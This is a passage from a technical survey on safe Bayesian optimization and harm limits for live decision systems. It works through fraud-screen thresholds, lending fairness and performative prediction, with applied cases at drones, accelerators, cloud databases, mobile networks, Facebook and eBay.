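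Choosing the units is also difficult. Holtz and colleagues used observational data to find similar listings. A payment company could group merchants where the same stolen cards tend to appear. Larger clusters contain more of the interference, but there are fewer of them to compare.

If the company alternates between settings from week to week, the main danger is that one week's setting affects the next week's results. Thieves who find a lenient fraud screen one week may still be sending payments the next. The company can exclude the first days after each change from the analysis or use longer periods, and it should count each fraud in the week of the payment, not the week it was reported.

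The company could also treat the share of payments in the trial as a second parameter, alongside θ. In the reviewer example, it would count missed frauds across the whole system and raise the share from 5% to 25%, where the total is still within the limit. A certificate for θ = 0.70 at a 25% share would not cover a full rollout, and the company would see the rise from 318 to 376 missed frauds as a warning before it went further.

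Measuring harm to the whole population takes labels from payments outside the trial group as well as inside it. Harm that falls outside the company is harder to include. If a tighter screen pushes fraud onto another payment company, only that company has the records of it.

### Lending and the outcome curve

A threshold can also change the people it applies to. Liu and colleagues studied a bank that lends to applicants with credit scores above a threshold, which may differ between two groups. When a borrower repays, the bank earns money and the borrower's score rises. A default costs the bank money and lowers the borrower's score. The average change in group k's score is:

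Δμ_k = Σ_x π_k(x) × a_k(x) × Δ(x)

Here π_k(x) is the share of the group with score x, a_k(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in their score from a loan. The model assumes that a refusal doesn't change scores on average.

In the paper's simulations, a repaid loan raises the score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank needs a higher chance to break even, 80% if a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns.

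Take an invented group with five equal bands of applicants. The bank lends to the most reliable band first, then adds the others in turn:

| Share of the group with loans | Chance of repayment in the last band added | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.3 |
| 80% | 45% | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −15.0 |

Liu and colleagues call a graph of these changes the outcome curve. It rises while the bank adds people who are likely to repay, then falls. In their terms, a group suffers active harm when its average change is negative, and relative harm when it does worse than it would under a bank that maximized its profit. Here, a profit-maximizing bank would lend only to the most reliable band. It would do no active harm, but the group would miss the larger gain from lending to the second band. They prove that profit maximization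 never causes active harm in their model, as long as the bank needs better odds of repayment than the borrower does.

They then added two common fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. For example, suppose the bank lends to 90% of a much larger and better-off group. Demographic parity then requires it to lend to 90% of the invented group too, which lowers that group's average score by about 7 points. Equal opportunity can also lead the bank to make fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit.

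Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18% of the modelled population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group, while profit maximization and equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies caused active harm. The scores and repayment rates came from real data, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points were assumptions. The result therefore shows that the harm is possible but gives little indication of how large it would be. Liu and colleagues also show that if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, fairness rules are less likely to do harm, because the bank was already lending too little.

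A safe-set method can include this kind of harm. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019), which builds on the same model, suggests requiring the net impact of lending on each group to be positive. For a harm function, this becomes:

g_k(θ) = −Δμ_k(θ) ≤ 0

The outcome curve has a single peak, so the safe range has no gaps. A threshold can be too strict as well as too lenient. If the bank requires the invented group to do at least as well as under profit maximization, lending rates from 20% to about 61% meet the requirement, and rates below or above that range fail.

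The bank would have to follow borrowers' scores until most defaults had occurred. In the 2003 data, that took 18 to 24 months, so each trial would need a long wait or one of the corrections for late harm. The bank should also follow the applicants it refused, to check whether refusals really do them no harm.

### When people react to the threshold

The bank in this model knows how borrowers' scores will respond to a loan. Usually, the operator has to learn the response by changing the rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues describe it with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that appears after the operator deploys θ. The loss that matters is the one on those cases, which they call the performative risk:

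PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on cases drawn from D(θ)]

The harm function g(θ) has had this form from the start, but companies often instead calculate the harm that a new setting would have done on the cases that arrived under the old one.

Suppose a setting θ′ would have this harm on the payments that arrive while θ is in force:

harm = 2.5 × θ′ + 1.5 × θ

The first term rises because a looser screen approves more of the fraud that arrives. The second rises because thieves send more when they know that the screen is loose. Once they have adjusted to a setting, its harm is 4 × θ, which gives 1.2 at θ = 0.30. Each month, the company picks the loosest setting that would have had a harm of exactly 2.0 on last month's payments:

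| Month | Setting | Harm expected from last month's payments | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | – | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.00 | 2.06 |

The settings approach 0.50, where the company's calculation is correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because repeating the calculation on the new data gives the same answer. But along the way, the company breaks the limit every other month. If the thieves' reaction changed the harm more than the screen itself did, the swings would grow instead of shrinking.

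Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for retrained models. They measure how far the population shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that one distribution has to move to become another, and assume that it is at most ε for each unit of change in the model. Retraining then converges if:

ε < γ / β

Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so each retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0 forever.

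A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest error. In another example, the chance of heads on a coin depends partly on the prediction. With a natural bias of 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model has a parameter of 0.25, but 0.33 gives the lowest error because a stronger prediction makes the coin more predictable. A lender could similarly improve its accuracy by charging risky borrowers so much that more of them default. The harm function in a safe-set method should therefore count defaults or losses rather than prediction errors.

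With harm defined that way, SafeOpt can in principle account for people's reactions, because it measures each setting while that setting is in force. Each trial has to last until people have finished reacting, and L has to cover the reaction. In this example, counting only the payments that already arrive would suggest L = 2.5, but the true value is 4. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same population. If thieves remember an earlier loose screen, the harm at a given setting also depends on earlier settings, and the company needs the methods designed for changing conditions.

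### Loosening with a margin for the reaction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, turned this idea into a procedure for choosing thresholds. It starts from a setting with no harm at all, such as refusing every application, and loosens in steps. In the notation used here, each step goes to the loosest θ for which:

ĝ(θ) + margin + τ × (θ − θ_{t−1}) ≤ c

The estimate ĝ(θ) is the harm that θ would have done on the cases from the last step. The margin covers chance. Li and colleagues give several formulas for it, the simplest of which comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

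margin = √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of cases in each step, harm is a share between 0 and 1, and δ′ is the total failure probability divided by the largest number of steps the procedure might take. The rule's last term, which contains the factor τ, accounts for the population's reaction. A longer step needs a larger margin below the limit.

The theorem requires τ to be an upper bound on the strength of people's reaction, meaning that moving the threshold by one unit shifts the distribution of losses by at most τ in Wasserstein distance. If this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting keeps harm within the limit both immediately after the change and once people have reacted. The procedure stops when its steps become too short, and the final harm is then within a chosen distance of the limit.

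In the payment example, the strength of the reaction is 1.5. With τ = 3 and a margin of 0.08, the company would move its threshold from 0.30 to 0.43, then 0.47, then 0.48, and the harm would rise to about 1.91 without crossing 2.0. With τ = 0.5, which is too low, its first step would go to 0.54, where the harm is 2.16.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a set of credit records in which half of the applicants had defaulted. The system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent the others to a person. The simulated applicants lowered their risk score by 0.3 whenever this was enough to get them approved. Each step used 2,000 records, and the share of all applicants who were approved and then defaulted was limited to 30%. The procedure stayed safe as long as τ was high enough, though larger values of τ led to more and shorter steps. Some values below the theoretical minimum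 also kept the final risk within the limit, which suggests that the minimum is higher than necessary in this case.

They also set a limit on the average of the worst 10% of losses. This required 10,000 records per step because most applicants never default, so their records provide little information about severe losses.

These tests don't resolve the hardest practical problem, which is setting τ. The researchers wrote the rule for how applicants react, so they could check how large τ had to be. A real lender would have to estimate τ from how applicants reacted to earlier changes, and applicants may react more strongly once advice on beating the system spreads. The procedure also requires knowing what harm a looser setting would have done to the last batch of applicants. The stored records include every outcome, but a payment company has selective labels, meaning it sees outcomes only for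 the payments it lets through. It would need random checks above the current threshold before it could use the procedure.

### Certifying long-term effects from past decisions

Before a bank applies a new lending rule, it may want to know whether the rule will leave a group better off in two years. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called ELF. Unlike the bank in the lending model, ELF doesn't need a formula for how loans affect people. It uses records of past decisions, each with the person's features and group, the decision, and a later outcome such as the savings rate two years afterwards.

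If I is the later outcome, with higher values better, the harm function for group k is:

g_k(θ) = b_k − E[I under θ, given group k]

The baseline b_k could be the group's average outcome under the present rule, and the harm limit is zero. ELF estimates the new rule's outcome by weighting past cases, as in the earlier estimates of a new policy's harm from data collected under a safe policy.

The method splits the records in two. It uses one part to find an accurate candidate that seems likely to pass, and the other to calculate an upper bound on g_k for each group. If every bound is below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the bank keeps its current rule.

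Weber and colleagues prove, separately for each group k, that the chance of returning a model that harms that group is at most δ_k. The method tests only one candidate, which has to pass every test, so the argument for shared thresholds applies here too. If every δ_k is 10%, the chance of returning a model that harms at least one group is also at most 10%.

The experiments used records of young people in US foster care to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care, on the idea that such predictions might influence who gets extra financial help. The two groups were Black and white young people, with a δ of 10% for each. In the main test's 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke either group's limit. Methods designed for other definitions of fairness always broke the limit for Black young people and often or always broke the one for white young people.

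ELF was also fairly accurate. With 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, and the gap shrank as the data grew. It never returned a model with fewer than 1,000 records, but returned one 91% of the time with 4,096. It needed more data when predictions had little influence on later outcomes, because the effect was harder to separate from chance.

Weber and colleagues generated the later outcomes in these tests from a formula in which a positive prediction directly improved a person's outcome, and they also resampled the job labels. The tests support the statistical guarantee but are not evidence that any such model would help young people leaving care.

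A safe-set method could use g_k(θ) as one more constraint, and ELF's test could certify a first step from existing records. But the weighting works only if the old rule made some decisions at random. The bank would need to have lent to a small random share of the applicants it normally refuses, including enough people from each group, and then followed them for two years.

The guarantee also assumes that a decision has the same effect on a person whichever rule produced it. This may fail if the new rule changes how many other people get the same decision. A business loan may help its owner less when the bank has also financed three competitors on the same street. Weber and colleagues say the main limitation is the assumption that the world stays the same, because the longer the bank waits for outcomes, the older its evidence becomes. If outcomes take two years, even the bank's newest complete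 records describe loans made two years ago.

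## Use in working systems

Safe-set methods are easiest to test on machines, where a trial gives its result in seconds or minutes instead of years. But Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* that earlier applications to safety-critical systems were mostly simulations. Of the tests described above, those on film ratings and injured rats replayed stored data, while those on the robot arm, the pendulum, the small quadcopter and the patient with spinal stimulation were live.

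### Drones and particle accelerators

The drone test described earlier, in which 30 flights tuned two control gains without breaking the limit, also appears in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) present it as the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. They gave each five-second flight a penalty that rose with the drone's distance from its target, its movement and the controller's effort. They had no separate measure of danger, so they based the harm limit on the starting controller's penalty. An unstable drone usually gets a high penalty, so this limit also excludes most controllers that would crash.

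The limit had to be higher than the starting controller's cost, because without that slack the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring controller as safe.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with the gains about which the model was least certain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) worked on a much larger scale, tuning an X-ray laser and a high-intensity proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland with up to 16 parameters and 224 constraints. SafeOpt originally listed every candidate, which is infeasible with that many parameters.

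Kirschner and colleagues' version of safe Bayesian optimization also limits the size of each step, and they report promising results on both machines. A payment company could do the same by capping how far it raises θ in one week. The cap would keep an error in the model from causing a large jump, but it wouldn't guarantee that the new threshold is safe.

The European XFEL, a large X-ray laser in Germany, needs extremely precise timing to record very fast chemical processes. Lasers carry a timing signal over 3.4 km, and a controller with two gains keeps each laser or link synchronized. Lübsen and colleagues wanted to reduce the timing error without ever letting it exceed a limit. They tested the XFEL's own system only in simulation, with five controllers and ten gains.

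The algorithm searches the space of settings one line at a time, which makes the edge of the safe set easy to find. Along each line, it first expands the safe set, then freezes the set and refits the model to look for the smallest timing error. If the set were not frozen, the refitted model could assume a smoother function, and the algorithm could then classify new settings as safe on weak evidence. In simulation, the method found the best setting after an average of 296 trials over ten starting points, compared with 671 for SafeOpt with the same line search.

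The physical test used a laboratory system with one laser and one link. The method found a good setting in about 80 seconds, using one-second measurements. Nelder-Mead, a classical search method without a safe set, sometimes failed with measurements that short. It did equally well with ten-second measurements but took about 400 seconds.

This is good evidence that the method is fast and tolerates noise. The safety proof is less informative, because it assumes that the model's upper bound lies above the true timing error at every setting. Lübsen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such a model requires prior knowledge that is usually unavailable.

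### A cloud database

*Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) presents OnlineTune, a method for tuning databases that are already in use. It tunes 40 parameters of the database program MySQL, such as the memory available for sorting, and each trial lasts three minutes. The harm limit requires the database to perform at least as well as it would with the default settings chosen by experienced administrators.

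Earlier tuning programs experimented on a copy of the database. When Zhang and colleagues ran two of them, 50% to 70% of the settings the programs tried were worse than the default. The database also hung twice because a setting required more memory than the machine had.

OnlineTune uses a Gaussian process with the current workload as context. It groups similar workloads, fits a separate model to each group, and searches a small region around the best setting found so far. A setting in that region must have a lower bound on performance above the limit and satisfy a list of rules drawn from database experts.

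The rules matter because the model assumes that nearby settings behave alike, which is false for some parameters. For example, one parameter limits how many threads, or parallel tasks, can run at once, but 0 means no limit. Good results at 0 may therefore lead the model to try 1, which slows the database badly. An expert rule blocks values below half the number of processors.

However, if the model keeps recommending a setting that a rule forbids, OnlineTune eventually tries it and relaxes the rule if such trials go well. This is reasonable when the rule is advice about performance, but one trial that breaks the memory rule could hang the database. Zhang and colleagues let the operator decide how much evidence it takes to override each rule, so the operator should make the memory rule very hard to override.

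In tests with three changing workloads, each lasting 400 trials, OnlineTune caused no system failures. The methods designed for offline tuning chose unsafe settings in 22.2% to 97.8% of trials, and OnlineTune made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe choices. Its total performance was 16.2% to 21.9% better than the administrators' default. The tests ran real database software on a cloud machine, but the workloads came from standard benchmarks rather than customers.

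The researchers also replayed six hours of activity from a real application. OnlineTune chose several unsafe settings at first, all of which performed within 10% of the default. In another test, it chose some settings slightly slower than the default after the workload switched from processing transactions to analysing data. Part of the difficulty may be that there is no margin between the default setting and the limit.

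The limit is also hard to know exactly, because the default isn't running while OnlineTune tries other settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest predicting the default's performance from past data. If the prediction is too low, the limit becomes too lenient.

Staying safe sometimes slowed OnlineTune's search. On a fixed transaction workload, ordinary Bayesian optimization came within 10% of the estimated best performance after 74 trials, while OnlineTune needed 176 and ended with a slightly smaller gain. On the two other fixed workloads, OnlineTune found better settings than ordinary Bayesian optimization. OnlineTune was less safe with very short trials, because performance over five seconds is too noisy to judge a setting by.

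### Mobile networks

In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) of Ericsson, a network equipment maker, apply safe-set tuning to mobile antennas. Their method, CoSBO, adjusts an antenna's tilt or beam width, and the safety constraint requires that enough users have an acceptable signal. They tested it only in simulation.

Measuring one setting in a live network can take a day, so CoSBO uses data from another antenna to reduce the number of trials. To tune a new antenna's tilt, it compares how that antenna and others responded to changes in beam width. It then copies ten tilt results from the most similar antenna into the new antenna's model, giving them less weight than the new antenna's own results.

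The simulations covered 15 networks, with ten starting points each and 60 trials per run. When CoSBO used data from a well-matched antenna, it found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt, which could save a week in a live network. When the antennas were poorly matched, it was about as fast as SafeOpt.

The borrowed data also affect which settings count as safe. In one example, the new antenna started with three separate safe regions based on these data. The search therefore doesn't get stuck at the gaps between regions, as SafeOpt does, but the new antenna may not behave like the one that supplied the data, and the first trial in a new region would test this on real users. The comparison with poorly matched antennas measured how quickly the search found good settings, so it is weak evidence about safety. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum correlation before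 CoSBO borrows any data.

A payment company would face the same risk if it used results from grocery stores to certify a threshold for gift cards.

### Ranking at Facebook

Facebook and eBay have published accounts of tuning live decision systems with Bayesian optimization. In both cases, the optimizer could run a setting without first certifying it as safe.

Letham and colleagues describe a ranking experiment at Facebook that tuned six parameters of the system that selects items for a ranking model, such as how many items to retrieve at each stage. The aim was to raise one metric while keeping another above a minimum. The trials were A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to different versions of a system and compare the results.

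After the first 31 settings, the optimizer proposed three more. One met the constraint and did better than the existing system and all 31 earlier settings. Letham and colleagues report the changes only relative to the largest one, so the absolute size of the gain is unknown. Settings that raised the first metric tended to lower the second, and the optimizer proposed settings close to the limit, where a small error in the model can cause a setting predicted to be safe to breach it.

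Their method, noisy expected improvement, deals with the problem that the best result so far may have been lucky. It draws many possible versions of the true results from the Gaussian process. For each version, it finds the best setting that meets the constraint and calculates how much a new setting would be expected to improve on it. The final score is the average:

score(θ) = (1/K) × Σ_k EI_k(θ)

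K is the number of versions and EI_k(θ) is the expected improvement in version k, reduced by the chance that θ breaks the constraint. In simulations on four problems, this method found better settings than the alternatives on three and tied with one alternative on the fourth. Handling noise well makes the search more efficient, but it doesn't rule out risky trials.

Facebook also used the method to tune seven parameters of the compiler that runs its website's code, aiming to reduce processor time without raising peak memory use. This experiment replayed a sample of user traffic on isolated machines, so a bad setting could not slow the site. The first 30 of the 100 tests used quasirandom settings, and test 83 gave the best result that met the memory constraint.

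The median probability of meeting that constraint was 0.77 for the initial settings and 0.89 for those the optimizer proposed. A safe-set method that required a probability of 95% would have excluded more than half of the settings in each group. Running those settings anyway made sense because the machines were isolated.

Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* reports dozens of such tuning experiments on the company's internal systems. Each A/B test may take a week or longer, so running fewer trials saves a lot of time.

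### Advertisement filters at eBay

The eBay example is more like the payment screen because it tunes a single decision threshold. Advertisements must pass a quality filter to appear in search results. In *AFA*, Gharibshah, Rahman and Bagherjeiran describe a system that moves the filter's cut-off to show more advertisements while keeping the click rate (the share of displayed advertisements that users click) close to its previous level.

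AFA started with three randomly chosen thresholds and proposed three more, one per week, after live A/B tests. The whole process took four weeks, compared with 12 for manual tuning. eBay then tested both final thresholds for two weeks:

| Change from the existing system | Manual tuning | AFA |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements shown per search | +0.79% | +0.88% |
| Click rate | −0.66% | −0.18% |
| Quality score | +0.05% | +0.09% |
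| Revenue | −0.22% | +0.01% |

Gharibshah and colleagues describe these results as improvements of 80% in quality and 44% in revenue. But the two quality gains were 0.09% and 0.05%, and the two revenue figures differ by only 0.23 percentage points.

Changes this small are hard to measure. If users clicked on 2% of advertisements, for example, measuring a change in the click rate to within 0.18% would require about 120 million views in each group.

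AFA enforced its limit on the click rate by giving a lower score to any threshold that broke the limit in a trial. It could apply this penalty only after the A/B test had measured the drop in click rate, and by then users had already seen the less relevant advertisements.

The model could not have been used to certify a new threshold as safe either. Gharibshah and colleagues describe a white-noise kernel, which treats results at different settings as unrelated, so a trial at one threshold gives no information about another.

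Gharibshah and Rahman, in *Lessons Learned from Applying Bayesian Optimization to Hyperparameter Tuning in Ad Selection*, report that as eBay expanded the system, good settings often stopped being the best within days because of seasonal changes, new policies or new advertising campaigns. eBay responded by running A/B tests continuously on a changing selection of settings. It also tried simulated auctions to reduce live testing, but the simulations sometimes misled the optimizer.

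eBay had rules to protect advertisement quality, fairness to advertisers, legal compliance and speed. Engineers built these rules into the step that proposes new settings, and started the search from settings they knew to be safe or representative. This resembles a seed set with a fixed boundary around it. A safe-set method would widen the boundary as evidence came in, whereas eBay's engineers had to update their rules by hand. Gharibshah and Rahman call the rules "static and brittle" and recommend methods that learn the constraints from data.

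Uncertified trials are easier to defend for an advertisement filter than for credit or fraud decisions, where a bad week can cost individual people money. Certification is also easier for advertisements, because clicks arrive almost immediately, while a payment company may wait 12 weeks for fraud reports.

### Controls around a live trial

A company that can't certify a setting as safe can still limit harm by trying it on a small share of cases first, watching metrics that must not get worse, and returning to the old setting early if they do. These controls take effect only after a trial has begun, so the trial may harm some people before the company stops it.

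The difference is clearest when the evidence is weak. Suppose the payment company runs a new threshold on 1% of its payments for a week and finds 12 approved frauds among 500 payments. The estimated harm is 2.4 per 100, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 4.2. Because the interval extends below and above 2.0, the trial continues if the company stops only when harm is clearly above 2.0, but can't continue if the company requires a certificate.

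Early stopping works best when outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose the new threshold has a true harm of 4.0 and the company uses the betting test described earlier, this time betting that the setting is unsafe. The test would need about 400 payments with known outcomes, including 16 approved frauds, to end the trial. If outcomes take time to arrive, the company keeps approving payments while it waits. The table shows the total number of frauds approved in the trial, assuming that every outcome takes equally long to arrive:

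| Share of payments in the trial | Outcomes known at once | After one week | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 36 | 256 |
| 10% | 16 | 216 | 2,416 |
| 100% | 16 | 2,016 | 24,016 |

When outcomes are known immediately, the size of the trial doesn't affect the number of frauds. A trial on all payments would end within an hour and a half, and one on 1% of payments would take almost six days. When outcomes take 12 weeks to arrive, starting with a small share of payments prevents nearly all of the loss. Early stopping alone would therefore protect a database with three-minute trials much better than it would protect a fraud screen.

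The company should also keep checking the old setting on payments outside the trial, so it knows whether that setting is still safe to return to.

A small trial can also be part of a certificate. In the earlier example, 3 in every 100 payments scored between 0.30 and 0.35, and the upper bound on harm at θ = 0.30 was 1.28. If the company used 0.35 for a random share s of its payments, the harm averaged over all payments would be at most:

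1.28 + 3 × s

This stays within the limit of 2.0 as long as s is at most 24%, so the company could try 0.35 on almost a quarter of its payments without assuming anything about how fast harm changes with θ. The limit would hold even if every newly approved payment were fraudulent.

This limit applies to the average over all payments, but harm within the trial group could be as high as 4.28. The calculation also assumes that the trial doesn't attract more fraud, but thieves might resubmit a blocked payment until it fell into the trial group. The company could make this harder by assigning whole cards to the trial instead of single payments. It would still need separate evidence before using 0.35 for everyone, because interference can make a small trial look safer than a full rollout would be.
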